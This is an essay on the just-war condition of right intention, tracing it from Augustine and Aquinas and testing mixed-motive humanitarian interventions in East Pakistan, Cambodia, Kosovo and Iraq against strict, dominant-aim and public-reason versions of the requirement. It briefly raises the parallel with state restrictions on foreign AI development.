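# Right intention and mixed motives: what the ethics of humanitarian intervention implies for restrictions on foreign AI development

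## What right intention means and where the requirement comes from

Just-war theory sets conditions for going to war justly and for fighting justly. Christian theologians developed it from late antiquity onward, jurists of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries brought it into the law of nations, and philosophers still work within it. It lies between pacifism, which rejects all war, and realism, which denies that moral judgement applies to relations between states. One of its conditions, right intention, requires that a state with a good reason for war fight for that reason and not use it as a pretext for other aims.

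States seldom act from a right intention alone. A government that sends troops to stop a massacre abroad may also want fewer refugees, a friendlier regime on its border or a weaker rival. Just-war theorists have long disputed whether such interests affect the justice of the intervention.

### The conditions for going to war

Theorists separate the justice of resorting to war (*jus ad bellum*) from the justice of conduct within it (*jus in bello*). Right intention belongs to the first. The philosopher Seth Lazar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War*, gives the usual list of six conditions:

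- just cause: the war is an attempt to avert a wrong of the right kind, such as an invasion or a massacre;
- legitimate authority: whoever wages the war has the standing to do so, which in practice has usually meant a state;
- right intention: the state means to achieve the just cause, and does not use it as an excuse for some wrongful end;
- reasonable prospect of success: the war is likely enough to achieve its aims;
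- proportionality: the good that the war does outweighs the harm;
- last resort: no less harmful way of achieving the just cause exists.

Philosophers disagree about how strictly these conditions bind. Brian Orend's *War* (2002), the older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, holds that a war is unjust unless the state satisfies all six. It treats cause, intention and authority as matters of duty, and the other three as judgements about expected consequences. Lazar thinks a checklist is unhelpful. He holds that only proportionality and last resort are strictly necessary, because a war that fails the other tests may still be a state's least awful option. He adds that right intention may be irrelevant, and that if it does matter, its absence counts against a war but its presence never counts in favour of one.

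Orend and Lazar also word the condition differently. For Orend, a state must intend to fight "only for the sake of a just cause", and any other intention leads to moral corruption. Lazar's wording excludes only a state that uses the cause as an excuse for a wrongful end. A government that sincerely wants to stop a massacre but also wants a naval base on the coast nearby fails Orend's test. It may well pass Lazar's, since the massacre is not an excuse and the base need not be a wrongful end if the new authorities freely agree to it. Most of the cases that divide theorists likewise fail Orend's test but may pass Lazar's.

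### From Augustine to Aquinas

The concern with the will of those who fight goes back to Augustine (354–430), bishop of Hippo in Roman North Africa. In *Reply to Faustus the Manichaean*, he defended the wars of Moses against criticism from the followers of Mani, a rival religious group whose teachers attacked the Old Testament. Moses, he wrote, had acted in obedience to God and without ferocity. Augustine then asked what is evil about war. He dismissed the deaths, since those killed would soon have died anyway, and answered that the "real evils in war" are "love of violence, revengeful cruelty, fierce and implacable enmity" and, later in the list, "the lust of power". Few theorists today would dismiss the deaths so readily, but the passage gave later writers the idea that the same fighting can be right or wrong depending on the will behind it.

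Augustine thought that good men generally go to war to punish these vices. The lust for power is therefore something a just war restrains in the enemy and something the just side must keep out of its own motives. He did not judge a war by the will alone, since in the next chapter of the same work he adds that a great deal depends on the war's causes and on the authority of those who undertake it.

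Augustine's plainest example of a bad will was conquest. Ninus, the legendary king of Assyria, made war on one neighbour after another, and in *City of God* Augustine called such war, waged from "mere lust of dominion", a "great robbery". But the peoples Ninus subdued had done him no harm, so he lacked a just cause as well as a good will. His example therefore doesn't settle how to judge a ruler who has a just cause but lacks a good will.

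Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274), the Dominican theologian, took up that harder case in his *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, question 40), where he asked whether waging war is always sinful. He answered that a war is just if it meets three conditions: the sovereign's authority, a just cause (those attacked must deserve it "on account of some fault"), and a rightful intention, by which the belligerents aim to advance good or avoid evil. He added that a war with legitimate authority and a just cause may still "be rendered unlawful through a wicked intention", in the older English translation on New Advent, *Question 40. War*. Alfred Freddoso's modern translation, *Question 40 War*, has "impermissible" for "unlawful" and "depraved" for "wicked". In both translations, the bad intention makes the war itself wrong, not only the ruler who wages it. Philosophers who think intentions are irrelevant to permissibility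 reject this claim.

Aquinas supported the condition with two quotations he attributed to Augustine. One is the list of evils from the reply to Faustus. The other contrasts wars waged from greed or cruelty with wars waged to secure peace, but a note in the New Advent text traces it to a collection of canon law, not to Augustine. So although the moral concern is Augustine's, Aquinas deserves much of the credit for making it a separate condition.

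His text helps less with mixed motives. He lists wicked intentions such as the thirst for vengeance and the lust for power, but he does not discuss a ruler who fights to protect the innocent and also expects to gain by it. Some later readers take this omission to mean that mixed motives are permitted. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* reports their view that the classic requirement allows several motives at once, as long as they do not include conquest, control of resources or vengeance.

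According to the same article, the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, who defended war on behalf of a tyrant's subjects, did not list right intention as a separate requirement, and later theorists often did not distinguish it from just cause. The requirement returned to prominence with humanitarian intervention, probably because in a war of self-defence the just cause and the state's own interest coincide, so nobody needs to ask which of them motivated the state. In a war for the sake of foreigners, the two can differ.

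### Intention, motive, justification and pretext

In a humanitarian intervention, a state or coalition (the intervener) uses force in another state, without the consent of that state's government, to protect people there from grave abuse. The lack of consent makes the practice troubling, and it also determines what counts as humanitarian intervention. *The Ethics of Armed Humanitarian Intervention* (Coady 2002) therefore includes the bombing of Serbia to protect the Albanians of Kosovo, but not the dispatch of troops to East Timor, because Indonesia agreed to it. Defenders of the practice set a high threshold for the abuse, and most of the literature repeats the political theorist Michael Walzer's phrase for it, acts "that shock the moral conscience of mankind".

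Writers disagree about what "humanitarian" means. Some reserve the word for interventions with purely humanitarian aims, while others define it by results. Coady objects to the second usage because people debating a proposed intervention need a vocabulary that does not assume it will succeed. The first usage has a similar problem, because if self-interest disqualifies an intervention by definition, nobody can ask whether self-interest makes a humanitarian intervention unjust. It seems better to require that an intervention aim to protect people, and to leave open what other aims it has.

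An everyday rescue shows how the remaining terms differ. A woman hears a child screaming in the house next door, gets no answer when she knocks, breaks a window and carries the child out. Her intention is what she sets out to do, including the results she means to bring about. Here she intends to get in and bring the child to safety. Her motive is the further goal or feeling that moves her to do it. It may be pity, or the hope that the authorities will at last investigate her neighbour, with whom she has quarrelled for years over a fence. If it is both, her motives are mixed. Her stated justification is what she tells the police, that the child was in danger.

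Now suppose that she had long wanted to search the neighbour's desk, and would have broken in that night whether or not anyone had screamed. The child was in danger, so her justification is still true, but it is a pretext because it does not explain why she acted. So proving that a massacre was under way does not prove that an intervener acted because of it. By contrast, the woman with the grudge did set out to save the child, and her grudge does not make the rescue a pretext.

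Eighteenth-century jurists drew part of this distinction. The Genevan Jean-Jacques Burlamaqui, in *Of the causes of war*, followed Grotius in separating the motives of a war from its justifying reasons, which "render, or seem to render, the war just". The literature on right intention is less careful to separate motive from intention. Orend counts a state's "actual motivation" as part of its intention, and the wicked intentions in Aquinas, vengeance and the lust for power, are motives in the sense used here. John Stuart Mill insisted on keeping the two apart, which became important in the dispute over the invasion of Iraq.

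Two kinds of aim recur when states intervene. A protective aim is to prevent serious harm to people, whoever they are. A strategic aim is to gain or keep power, wealth or a lead over rivals. The term "national interest" blurs this distinction, since some writers, including Kofi Annan, would count preventing genocide anywhere as part of a democratic nation's interest.

Coady quotes President William McKinley's explanation of why the United States took the Philippines at the end of the nineteenth century, which includes both commercial and benevolent aims. McKinley said that handing the islands to France or Germany, America's commercial rivals, would be "bad business". He also thought the Filipinos were unfit to govern themselves, so the only option left was to take care of them, "and educate them and Christianize them". Coady observes that the Filipinos had been Christians for four centuries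 and had already had an independence movement for some years. McKinley may have been sincere, but we cannot tell from his words alone whether benevolence moved him or only made his commercial aims look respectable.

### Finding the intention of a state

The police can ask the woman who broke the window what she intended, but a state has no single mind to question. Presidents, ministers, generals and legislators all contribute to a decision for war, and they need not agree on what it is for. *Intending war rightly* (Grynaviski 2016) cites an article by Kenneth Shepsle whose title calls legislative intent an oxymoron because Congress is a "they" and not an "it".

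Suppose a parliament authorises force to stop a massacre. A third of those who vote for it want to save lives, a third want to stem a flow of refugees, and a third want to show allies that the country keeps its promises. The first two groups share an intention to stop the killing, because the refugees will keep coming until it stops. The third group is less dependable, because a few weeks of bombing might satisfy the allies whether or not it saved anyone. So people with different motives can share an intention, but only as long as their motives all require the same result.

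The same problem arises among the governments in a coalition, each of which has its own parliament. Officials add to the problem by giving one reason to the United Nations and another to voters, and the reasons change as a war goes on. The aims can change too. Coady points out that an intervention with no humanitarian motive at the start may acquire one later, and thought in 2002 that the American campaign in Afghanistan might do so.

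Philosophers disagree about whether a group can have intentions. Some think every collective act reduces to the acts of individuals, so "the state intended" is shorthand for what certain people intended. Others think some acts are the group's own and can't be reduced in this way. Lazar suspects that even where the reduction is possible, it may be too convoluted to be worthwhile.

In practice, people ascribe intentions to states in roughly three ways. One is to look at the aims of the leaders who made the decision. This fits Orend's view that the rules for going to war apply first to heads of state. It also has the advantage that leaders have minds, and sometimes leave diaries that record what they intended. But a president's private hopes may never affect the orders that the army carries out.

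Official plans, such as the authorising resolution, the military objectives and the budget for the occupation, are another guide to a state's intention. A plan can stay the same while its supporters disagree about why they support it, and it commits the state in a way that a private remark does not. But governments keep some plans secret and write others for an audience, and those written for an audience may be just another stated justification.

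The last is to infer the intention from the pattern of conduct, especially where protecting people and gaining an advantage require different actions. If the child is upstairs and the desk is downstairs, the way the woman turns is evidence of what she intends. For a state, the evidence includes what it bombs, which risks it accepts for its own soldiers, and when it leaves. A modern restatement in Providence, an American journal of Christianity and foreign policy, stresses that right intention has traditionally included the aim of a just peace, so conduct after the fighting counts too. The United States spent two years putting down armed resistance in the Philippines and stayed for about fifty, which is better evidence of its aims than McKinley's speech. Conduct can still mislead, because a badly run rescue and an insincere one may look alike from outside. Much of it also comes too late for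 anyone who must decide beforehand whether to support a war.

The three methods can give different answers about the same war. *Theories of War* (2012), an online text whose wording largely matches Orend's, suggests that international law leaves out right intention probably because a state's intent is so hard to prove. That difficulty is a good reason for courts to avoid the question, but the question may still have an answer, and the answer may still matter morally.

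### The dispute over mixed motives

There are three views on whether an intervener's aim of serving itself counts against the justice of an intervention that it also intends to protect people. The requirement view is that an intervention without right intention is unjust, though its defenders disagree about how pure the intention must be. The irrelevance view is that the intervener's intentions and motives do not affect whether the intervention is permissible. The evidence view is that intentions and motives matter as evidence of how the intervener will conduct the intervention and what it will achieve.

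The same mixture of aims appears in AI restrictions, a newer kind of policy by which a state limits the development of artificial intelligence outside its borders, for example through export controls on AI chips. A government that imposes them may want both to prevent serious harm and to stay ahead of a rival. AI restrictions normally work without force, and it is uncertain which of the views above applies to them.

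## Four interventions with mixed motives: East Pakistan, Cambodia, Kosovo and Iraq

Debates about right intention often centre on the same few wars. India's intervention in East Pakistan in 1971 and Vietnam's in Cambodia in 1978–79 ended mass killing, but both countries also wanted to weaken a hostile neighbour, and both justified their actions mainly as self-defence. NATO said in 1999 that it was bombing Yugoslavia to protect Kosovo's Albanians, but it also wanted to protect its own credibility. In Iraq in 2003, the United States and its allies overthrew a government guilty of mass murder, but the worst of the killing had taken place more than a decade earlier.

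### India in East Pakistan, 1971

Pakistan then consisted of two territories with some 1,600 kilometres of India between them. West Pakistanis dominated the army and the government, though the Bengali east had more people. In December 1970 the Awami League, an eastern party that wanted autonomy, won a majority in the national assembly. The military government refused to hand over power, and on 25 March 1971 the army attacked its opponents in Dhaka, the eastern capital, and then across the province. It killed students, politicians and large numbers of Hindus, and imprisoned the party's leader, Sheikh Mujibur Rahman. Bangladesh puts the deaths over the next nine months at three million, while a Pakistani commission of inquiry accepted only 26,000. Most independent estimates are several hundred thousand.

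According to UNHCR's *The State of the World's Refugees*, nearly a million people crossed into India within a month, and by the end of May more than 100,000 were arriving each day. India's figures reached ten million by the end of the year. Pakistan disputed them and in mid-September put the number at about two million, according to *Political and security questions*, a chapter of the United Nations' 1971 yearbook. Even allowing for some Indian exaggeration, the burden was heavy. In the spring India asked for $175 million to cover six months of relief. By October it expected to need $558 million, and a consortium of lenders led by the World Bank estimated $700 million for the full financial year.

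India refused from the start to let the refugees settle. This gave it a material interest in ending the repression, because while it lasted more refugees would come and those already in India would not go home. India also had a strategic interest unrelated to relief. It had already fought two wars with Pakistan over Kashmir. If Bangladesh became independent, Pakistan would lose more than half its population and India would no longer face a hostile army to its east. In August India signed a treaty of friendship with the Soviet Union, which gave it some protection against China, Pakistan's ally.

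Pakistan was helping Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, reach Beijing in secret. The Wire's *A diplomatic narrative of the 1971 war* gives this as a significant reason why the United States appeased Pakistan's rulers even after its consul general in Dhaka, Archer Blood, reported evidence of genocide.

India's diplomacy before the war can be read in two ways. India sheltered and armed Bengali guerrillas. In July it rejected a proposal, which Pakistan accepted, to station UN refugee officials on both sides of the border, and in the autumn it declined an American plan for both armies to pull back. These refusals look like obstruction if India wanted a war. But India replied to the July proposal that it was not stopping anyone from going home and that the exodus was continuing, which was true. Sending refugees back to the army they had fled would also have done little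 to protect them. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told the UN Secretary-General in November that only talks between Pakistan's rulers and the elected leaders of the east could reverse the flow. She called India's military measures entirely defensive.

Once the war had begun, India's representative, Samar Sen, told the Security Council that ten million refugees were "a kind of aggression" against India, a theory Pakistan's representative had already rejected as an Indian invention. Two days later Sen said that the annihilation of 75 million people on India's doorstep put India in mortal danger, which turned a humanitarian claim into one of self-defence. He also made the humanitarian claim openly, saying that India had "the purest of motives and the purest of intentions" in rescuing the people of East Bengal. India's stated aims also changed with events. On 18 November it told a UN committee that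 it had never advocated secession, and on 6 December it recognised Bangladesh.

Pakistan dated the Indian invasion to 21 November. Open war began on 3 December, when Pakistani aircraft struck airfields in northern India. The Indian army bypassed Pakistani strongpoints, advanced on Dhaka alongside the guerrillas, and accepted the surrender of the eastern garrison on 16 December. India had prepared for months. The delay made military sense because by December the monsoon floods had gone and snow was closing the Himalayan passes to Chinese troops. The killing continued while India prepared.

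Few governments accepted India's case. The Soviet Union vetoed an American draft resolution calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal, and on 7 December the General Assembly called for both by 104 votes to 11, with 10 abstentions. Somalia's delegate objected that no outside state had the right to impose a political solution on East Pakistan by military means.

Most of the refugees went home within a few months, and Indian troops left Bangladesh in March 1972. Bengalis took revenge on the Urdu-speaking minority, many of whom had sided with the Pakistani army, and India emerged as the dominant power in South Asia. Hathaway, Brower and colleagues (2013) nevertheless list the war among humanitarian interventions outside the UN system, regardless of how India justified it at the time.

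### Vietnam in Cambodia, 1978–79

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, took Phnom Penh in April 1975, emptied the towns and forced the population to work on the land. People died from execution, starvation and untreated disease. Yale University's Cambodian Genocide Program estimates about 1.7 million deaths in under four years, roughly a fifth of the population. Theorists agree that these abuses were grave enough to justify intervention, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them, along with the Holocaust, as an example of killing carried out by a government itself.

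Vietnam had reasons to act that had little to do with Cambodians. Khmer Rouge forces raided across the border from 1977, and in April 1978 they killed more than 3,000 civilians in the village of Ba Chuc. China armed Cambodia, while Vietnam drew closer to the Soviet Union and signed a treaty with it in November 1978. Vietnam's leaders wanted a friendly government next door, not a Chinese ally. They had helped the Khmer Rouge take power, and said little in public about how it treated its own people until relations collapsed at the end of 1977.

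Vietnam invaded on 25 December 1978 with more than 100,000 troops and a small front of Cambodian exiles, and took Phnom Penh on 7 January. Its representative then told the Security Council that there had been two separate wars, one in which Vietnam defended itself on its border and another in which the Cambodian people rose up and overthrew Pol Pot. Vietnam therefore did not justify its use of force as a rescue of Cambodians, and it denied having overthrown the government.

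There is reason to doubt that account, since an army does not have to occupy its neighbour's capital to repel border raids. Still, the raids would probably have resumed under any Khmer Rouge government, and the killing inside Cambodia would certainly have continued. Removing the regime therefore served Vietnam's security, its regional ambitions and the survival of the Cambodians, and we cannot tell from the invasion alone which of these Hanoi intended.

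Other governments judged the invasion harshly. The Soviet Union vetoed a resolution calling for foreign forces to leave. France's delegate warned that it was extremely dangerous to hold that a detestable regime justifies foreign intervention. The General Assembly let the ousted government keep Cambodia's seat, and in November 1979 it voted 91 to 21 to call for foreign forces to withdraw. Cold War alignment explains some of these votes, since China and the United States both wanted to check a Soviet ally.

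The mass killing stopped. Vietnam installed a government led largely by defectors from the Khmer Rouge and kept its army in the country until September 1989. China invaded northern Vietnam in retaliation in February 1979 and withdrew after a month. Hunger spread through Cambodia that year, hundreds of thousands of people fled to the Thai border, and the Khmer Rouge kept fighting from there with Chinese and Thai help. The parties signed a peace agreement in 1991, and the UN ran elections in 1993.

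Vietnam's longer stay, compared with India's departure after three months, does not by itself show that Vietnam wanted only control. India left behind a popular government and a defeated enemy, while Vietnam faced a surviving Khmer Rouge army with foreign backing, which might have returned if Vietnam had withdrawn early.

### NATO in Kosovo, 1999

Kosovo was a province of Serbia, then the larger of Yugoslavia's two republics. About nine in ten of Kosovo's people were Albanian. Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, took away the province's autonomy in 1989. An Albanian guerrilla force, the Kosovo Liberation Army, later began attacking police and officials, and from early 1998 Serbian and Yugoslav forces responded by assaulting villages. The fighting drove some 400,000 people from their homes before NATO intervened, according to *The Kosovo Report* (2000) by the Independent International Commission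 on Kosovo, an expert panel initiated by the Swedish government. In January 1999 Serbian forces killed 45 Albanians in the village of Račak.

Perhaps two thousand people on all sides had died in Kosovo before the bombing, far fewer than in East Pakistan or Cambodia. NATO's governments acted mainly because they feared what would come next. Four years earlier, Bosnian Serb forces had murdered around 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica, in a part of Bosnia that the UN had declared safe. Coady, citing the scholar Adam Roberts, says the response in Kosovo was partly a reaction to the shame of having stood by during earlier horrors. Shame is hard to classify as a motive because it concerns one's own record, and so is not pure concern for the victims, but has little to do with power or wealth.

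NATO also had more obvious interests at stake. It had threatened Milošević with air strikes since October 1998, and its leaders were due to celebrate its fiftieth anniversary in April 1999. If he ignored the threats without consequence, NATO's future threats would be less credible. Governments feared that refugees would destabilise Macedonia and Albania, and that a wider war might draw in Greece and Turkey, both NATO members.

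President Bill Clinton stated these interests openly. In a television address on 24 March 1999, the first day of the bombing, he said that the alliance was acting to protect thousands of innocent people, prevent a wider war and stand united with its allies. In a shorter statement the same day, he named three objectives for the strikes, of which the first was to demonstrate how seriously NATO opposed aggression and the second was to deter attacks on civilians.

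NATO's bombing campaign lasted 78 days. Clinton said at the outset that he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, which signaled to Milošević that he need not fear an invasion. For much of the campaign, pilots stayed above about 15,000 feet, out of reach of most Yugoslav anti-aircraft fire, and NATO lost nobody in combat. From that height, crews found it hard to tell a military column from a civilian one and could do little about small units going from house to house. On 14 April, NATO aircraft struck columns of refugees near Gjakova and killed about 70 people. Human Rights Watch, in *Civilian Deaths in the NATO Air Campaign* (2000), counted around 500 civilian deaths from the bombing as a whole.

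Meanwhile, Yugoslav forces emptied much of the province. The Commission reported that about 863,000 people fled or were driven abroad, another 590,000 were displaced within Kosovo, and around 10,000 died, most of them Albanians killed by Yugoslav forces. Critics of the war blame the bombing for this, and its defenders reply that Belgrade had already massed the troops to do it. The Commission held that the bombing created conditions that made the attacks on civilians feasible but did not provoke them. On any of these accounts, aircraft alone could not stop the expulsions as they happened.

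Milošević gave way in early June, and a NATO-led force entered Kosovo with the Security Council's approval. Most of the Albanian refugees returned within weeks. Despite the presence of NATO troops, Albanians then attacked Serbs and Roma, well over 100,000 of whom left.

The Council had never authorised the bombing, because Russia and China would have vetoed it, but it also rejected a Russian draft condemning the bombing, by 12 votes to 3. The Commission called the war "illegal but legitimate", because NATO lacked the Council's approval but diplomacy had run out and the war freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression under Serbian rule. Neither ground for legitimacy concerns NATO's motives. For future interventions, however, the Commission proposed that the direct protection of victims should be the overriding aim in every phase, which comes much closer to a requirement of right intention.

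### The United States and its allies in Iraq, 2003

Saddam Hussein's government committed its worst massacres well before the 2003 invasion. In 1988 its forces destroyed thousands of Kurdish villages in the Anfal campaign, and Human Rights Watch, in *Genocide in Iraq* (1993), estimated that they killed at least 50,000 people and possibly 100,000. That March they also gassed the town of Halabja, killing up to 5,000. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in Kuwait, they put down uprisings in the south and north and killed tens of thousands more. During the Anfal, the United States favoured Iraq in its war against Iran. It did not help the rebels in 1991, although American, British and French forces afterwards protected a Kurdish zone in the north. In 2003 the regime still tortured and executed its opponents, but no massacre on the earlier scale was under way or known to be imminent.

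The attacks of 11 September 2001 had made American leaders far less willing to tolerate a hostile government that might have chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If they sincerely feared an attack with such weapons, preventing it was a protective aim, though they hoped to protect mainly their own citizens. They also stood to gain a friendlier government in a region the world relied on for oil. How much that influenced them is still disputed.

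President George W. Bush gave several reasons from the beginning. In a radio address two days after the invasion, he said the mission was to disarm Iraq, to end its support for terrorism and "to free the Iraqi people". In February his secretary of state, Colin Powell, had told the Security Council that Iraq was hiding banned weapons and had links to al-Qaeda, and had also raised its human rights abuses. But the formal legal case for the war rested on disarmament and the resolutions Iraq had broken. In May 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy secretary of defense, told *Vanity Fair* that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction for bureaucratic reasons, because it was the one justification everyone could agree on. He also said that the regime's treatment of Iraqis was a reason to help them but would not by itself have justified risking American lives on such a scale.

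Later investigations undermined the reasons about weapons and terrorism. The Iraq Survey Group, which the American government had sent to look for the weapons, reported in 2004 that Iraq had no stockpiles. The commission that investigated the attacks of 2001 found no working partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda. The administration increasingly spoke of liberation and democracy. Bush had given that reason before and during the invasion, although critics sometimes suggest that the administration invented it afterward. But Wolfowitz's remark is good evidence that at least one senior official did not think it sufficient.

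The invasion began on 20 March, and American troops held Baghdad by 9 April. The force was large enough to defeat the Iraqi army but too small to police the country. General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, had told Congress in February that the occupation would need several hundred thousand soldiers, and Wolfowitz had publicly dismissed the estimate. Looters stripped ministries and hospitals. In May the occupation authority dissolved the Iraqi army and barred senior members of the ruling party from public posts, which left many armed men without pay or prospects. An insurgency followed, and then a war between Sunni and Shia militias.

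Iraqis voted in competitive national elections in 2005. Iraq Body Count, which compiles deaths from press and official reports, recorded more than 100,000 civilian deaths from violence between the invasion and the American withdrawal in December 2011. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers died. The Congressional Research Service estimated that Congress had approved about $800 billion for the war by 2011. In 2014 the Islamic State, a group that grew out of the insurgency, seized much of northern and western Iraq, and American forces returned.

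The lawyer Fernando Tesón and the political theorist Terry Nardin disagreed about whether a war with this record could count as humanitarian. The Carnegie Council's *Was the Iraq War a "Humanitarian" Intervention?* has students restage their exchange. Kenneth Roth, then head of Human Rights Watch, had already said in 2004 that it could not.

### The question each case isolates

| Case | Protective aim | Strategic aim | Main stated reason | Outcome |
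|---|---|---|---|---|
| East Pakistan, 1971 | Stop the army's killings and let refugees go home | Divide and weaken Pakistan | Self-defence against a "kind of aggression" by refugee flow, with some humanitarian appeals | Killings by the army ended; most refugees returned; India left within months |
| Cambodia, 1978–79 | Uncertain; not offered as the ground for force | Remove a hostile, Chinese-backed government | Self-defence on the border; denial of having overthrown the regime | Mass killing ended; Vietnam stayed for ten years |
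| Kosovo, 1999 | Protect Kosovo's Albanians | Preserve NATO's credibility and European stability | Protection of civilians, alongside regional stability and allied unity | Mass expulsion during the bombing, then return; reprisals against Serbs and Roma |
| Iraq, 2003 | Prevent attacks with banned weapons; end a tyranny | Gain a friendlier government in an oil region | Disarmament and terrorism; later, increasingly, liberation | Regime removed; insurgency, civil war and more than 100,000 civilian deaths |

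India's war is the clearest mixed case because it both rescued the Bengalis and broke up a rival. Theorists must decide whether the second result detracts from the first. Cambodia raises the question of whether an intervention needs a protective aim at all, or only needs to stop a slaughter. Nicholas Wheeler, a scholar of international relations, uses both cases to argue that good results can make an intervention humanitarian even if the motives were not.

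In Kosovo, NATO said it aimed to protect people, but it fought in a way that spared its own pilots and did some harm to those it meant to protect. The case therefore tests how far a war's conduct is evidence of its purpose. A democracy may sincerely want to save foreigners and still be unwilling to lose many soldiers doing so, so bombing from a great height may indicate a weak protective aim rather than a false one.

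In Iraq, the aim of ending a tyranny was distinct from the further reasons for wanting it ended, so the case tests whether only the aim matters or those reasons do too. It is a less clean test than the other cases because there was also no ongoing massacre to stop, and the invaders planned badly for the aftermath. Someone may condemn the war on either of these grounds without objecting to its motives.

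## Right intention as a requirement: pure, dominant and publicly acceptable aims

On the requirement view, an intervention without right intention is unjust. Defenders of this view disagree about what other aims a state may have when it sends troops to stop a massacre. The strictest allow none. More lenient writers require the protective aim to be dominant, or only to be one of the state's real aims. Grynaviski proposes a different test, which is whether the people to be helped could endorse the state's aims.

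### Only humanitarian aims

In the strictest version, an intervention is just only if the intervener aims to protect people and has no self-interested aim. The philosopher and lawyer Jean-Baptiste Jeangène Vilmer calls this complete disinterestedness in *Humanitarian Intervention and Disinterestedness* (2007). Orend's requirement that a state fight only for the sake of the just cause comes close to it.

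Hardly any real war meets a requirement of pure intention. Walzer wrote in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that he had found no clear example of humanitarian intervention, only mixed cases in which the humanitarian motive was one among several. He did not conclude that all of them were unjust. He counted India's war of 1971 as a humanitarian intervention because India's various motives converged on a single course of action, which was also what the Bengalis were asking for.

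Jeangène Vilmer thinks purely humanitarian intentions are impossible for states and would be undesirable anyway. He argues that intervention takes money and lives, so a state will undertake it only if it expects some gain. He also argues that a government exists to protect its own citizens, so it would be failing in its duty if it ignored their interests. The claim about what states will do is a generalisation and may have exceptions. The claim about duty does not fully support his conclusion, because a government can look after its citizens by limiting their losses in a rescue, without seeking to profit from it.

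Purity can also mean the absence of wrongful aims, whether or not they are selfish. Rosemary Hollis (1992), in *The Gulf War and Just War Theory*, applied a standard of this kind to the coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. It would apply in the same way to a humanitarian intervention, though that war was not one. Under this standard, all of a state's aims must be upright, and just aims do not excuse wrongful ones. The state must keep its aims upright for the whole war, say at the outset what would bring peace, and leave punishment to an impartial court.

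Hollis inferred eleven war aims from what the coalition said and did, ranging from the liberation of Kuwait to steady access to Gulf oil at predictable prices. She thought the liberation was a just aim. She was less sure about destroying more of Iraq's army than was necessary to expel it from Kuwait, and she rejected the punishment of Iraq and the death of Saddam Hussein as aims. On oil, she wrote that pursuing one's own interest is not unjust in itself, but becomes unjust if a state assumes that it can secure its access only by depriving others.

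This version is easier to defend than complete disinterestedness, since a wrongful aim is objectionable whatever else the state is doing. It is still very demanding, because one wrongful aim out of eleven is enough to fail. Hollis conceded that nobody could expect the coalition to meet the standard in full, and she used it to measure how well the coalition had done. Used that way, the standard no longer separates just wars from unjust ones, as a necessary condition should.

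### A dominant humanitarian aim

Most official statements of the requirement are less strict. In 2000, after the disputes over Kosovo and the failure to stop the genocide in Rwanda, the Canadian government set up the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty (ICISS). Its report, *The Responsibility to Protect* (2001), gives six criteria for military intervention that closely follow the traditional list. Under right intention, it says that the "primary purpose of the intervention must be to halt or avert human suffering".

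ICISS also ruled out intervening to alter borders, to advance one armed group's claim to self-determination, or to overthrow a government as such. An intervener may still have to disable a regime's capacity to harm its own people. It may occupy territory if necessary, but it must commit from the start to returning the territory or to running it temporarily under the United Nations.

The commission accepted other self-interested motives, calling mixed motives "a fact of life". It even thought they could be useful, because a government that asks its public to bear the cost and danger may need to point to some benefit at home, such as fewer refugees or no haven for terrorists nearby.

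To help establish that an intervener's purpose is the right one, the commission named three signs:

- several states act together, and not one alone;
- the people whom the intervention is meant to help support it;
- other countries in the region support it.

India's war in 1971 does badly by these standards. The Bengalis supported it, but India acted without other states, armed guerrillas who were fighting for independence, and recognised Bangladesh before the fighting was over. If India aimed at a new border from the start, ICISS would have to call the intervention unjustified, even though it ended the killing. The commission could defend that verdict by citing its worry that every state's internal order is at risk if rebels can win outside support through campaigns of violence. But that worry is a reason to discourage rebels, whatever India's motives were.

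It is also unclear whether the "primary" aim is the strongest one or one that would be enough on its own. Suppose an intervention will cost $10 billion, and a government would pay $6 billion to save the victims and $5 billion to be rid of the refugees. Together, the two aims are enough for it to send troops. Saving the victims is the stronger aim, but the government would not have acted on it alone. A second government faces the same cost and would pay $12 billion to save the victims and $15 billion to weaken a rival. It would have intervened just to save the victims, although it cares more about weakening the rival.

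One could also define the dominant aim as the one that prevails when the two conflict, for instance when troops can either guard a town full of refugees or pursue the rival's retreating army. This seems the best reading, because it concerns the moments when the intervener's other aims endanger the people it came to protect. However, nobody can then fully settle which aim is dominant until such a conflict arises. The report is also ambiguous because it moves from the primary purpose of an intervention to the primary motive of the state. A government that sets out to stop a massacre only so that refugees will go home has the right purpose but not a humanitarian motive.

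### One real aim among several

Amanda Porter (2010), in *The Ethics of Humanitarian Intervention*, defends a weaker condition, which requires only that "partly-altruistic intentions" direct the intervention. The state must really aim to protect people, but that aim need not outweigh its others. Porter urges just-war theorists to resist a trend towards dropping right intention and judging interventions mainly by their consequences.

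A real aim presumably has to affect what the state does, but it need not determine whether the state goes to war. A government might be certain to invade for strategic reasons and still send extra troops to guard villages because it cares about the people in them. This government satisfies the condition if "direct" means shaping the operation, but not if it means explaining the decision to go to war.

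Porter makes up for the weak condition on aims with strict conditions on conduct. Interveners must give special weight to harm to non-combatants, including unintended harm and even harm that comes mainly from unjust reprisals by the aggressor that they can anticipate. By this standard, NATO had to count any expulsions it could foresee in Kosovo against its bombing, even though Yugoslav forces carried them out.

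The weak version still excludes interventions that use a massacre purely as a pretext. Vietnam's 1978 intervention in Cambodia also fails if Vietnam's leaders cared only about their border and their influence there.

### Aims that others could endorse

Grynaviski argues that the traditional accounts go wrong because they rest on private reasons. His alternative draws on public reason, the idea, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, that citizens owe one another political justifications that the others could reasonably accept. In Grynaviski's model of "public intentions", an intention is right only if the group that the war is supposed to aid can endorse the motives behind the war, and the intervener can endorse the opportunities that the war gives to that group.

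The condition on motives allows a good deal of self-interest. It requires only that the people concerned could accept each motive, so nobody has to work out which motive was strongest. Bengalis could accept India's wish to send the refugees home, and by late 1971 many could also accept its wish to divide Pakistan. Cambodians could accept Vietnam's wish for a border without raids, but probably not an ambition to control their government.

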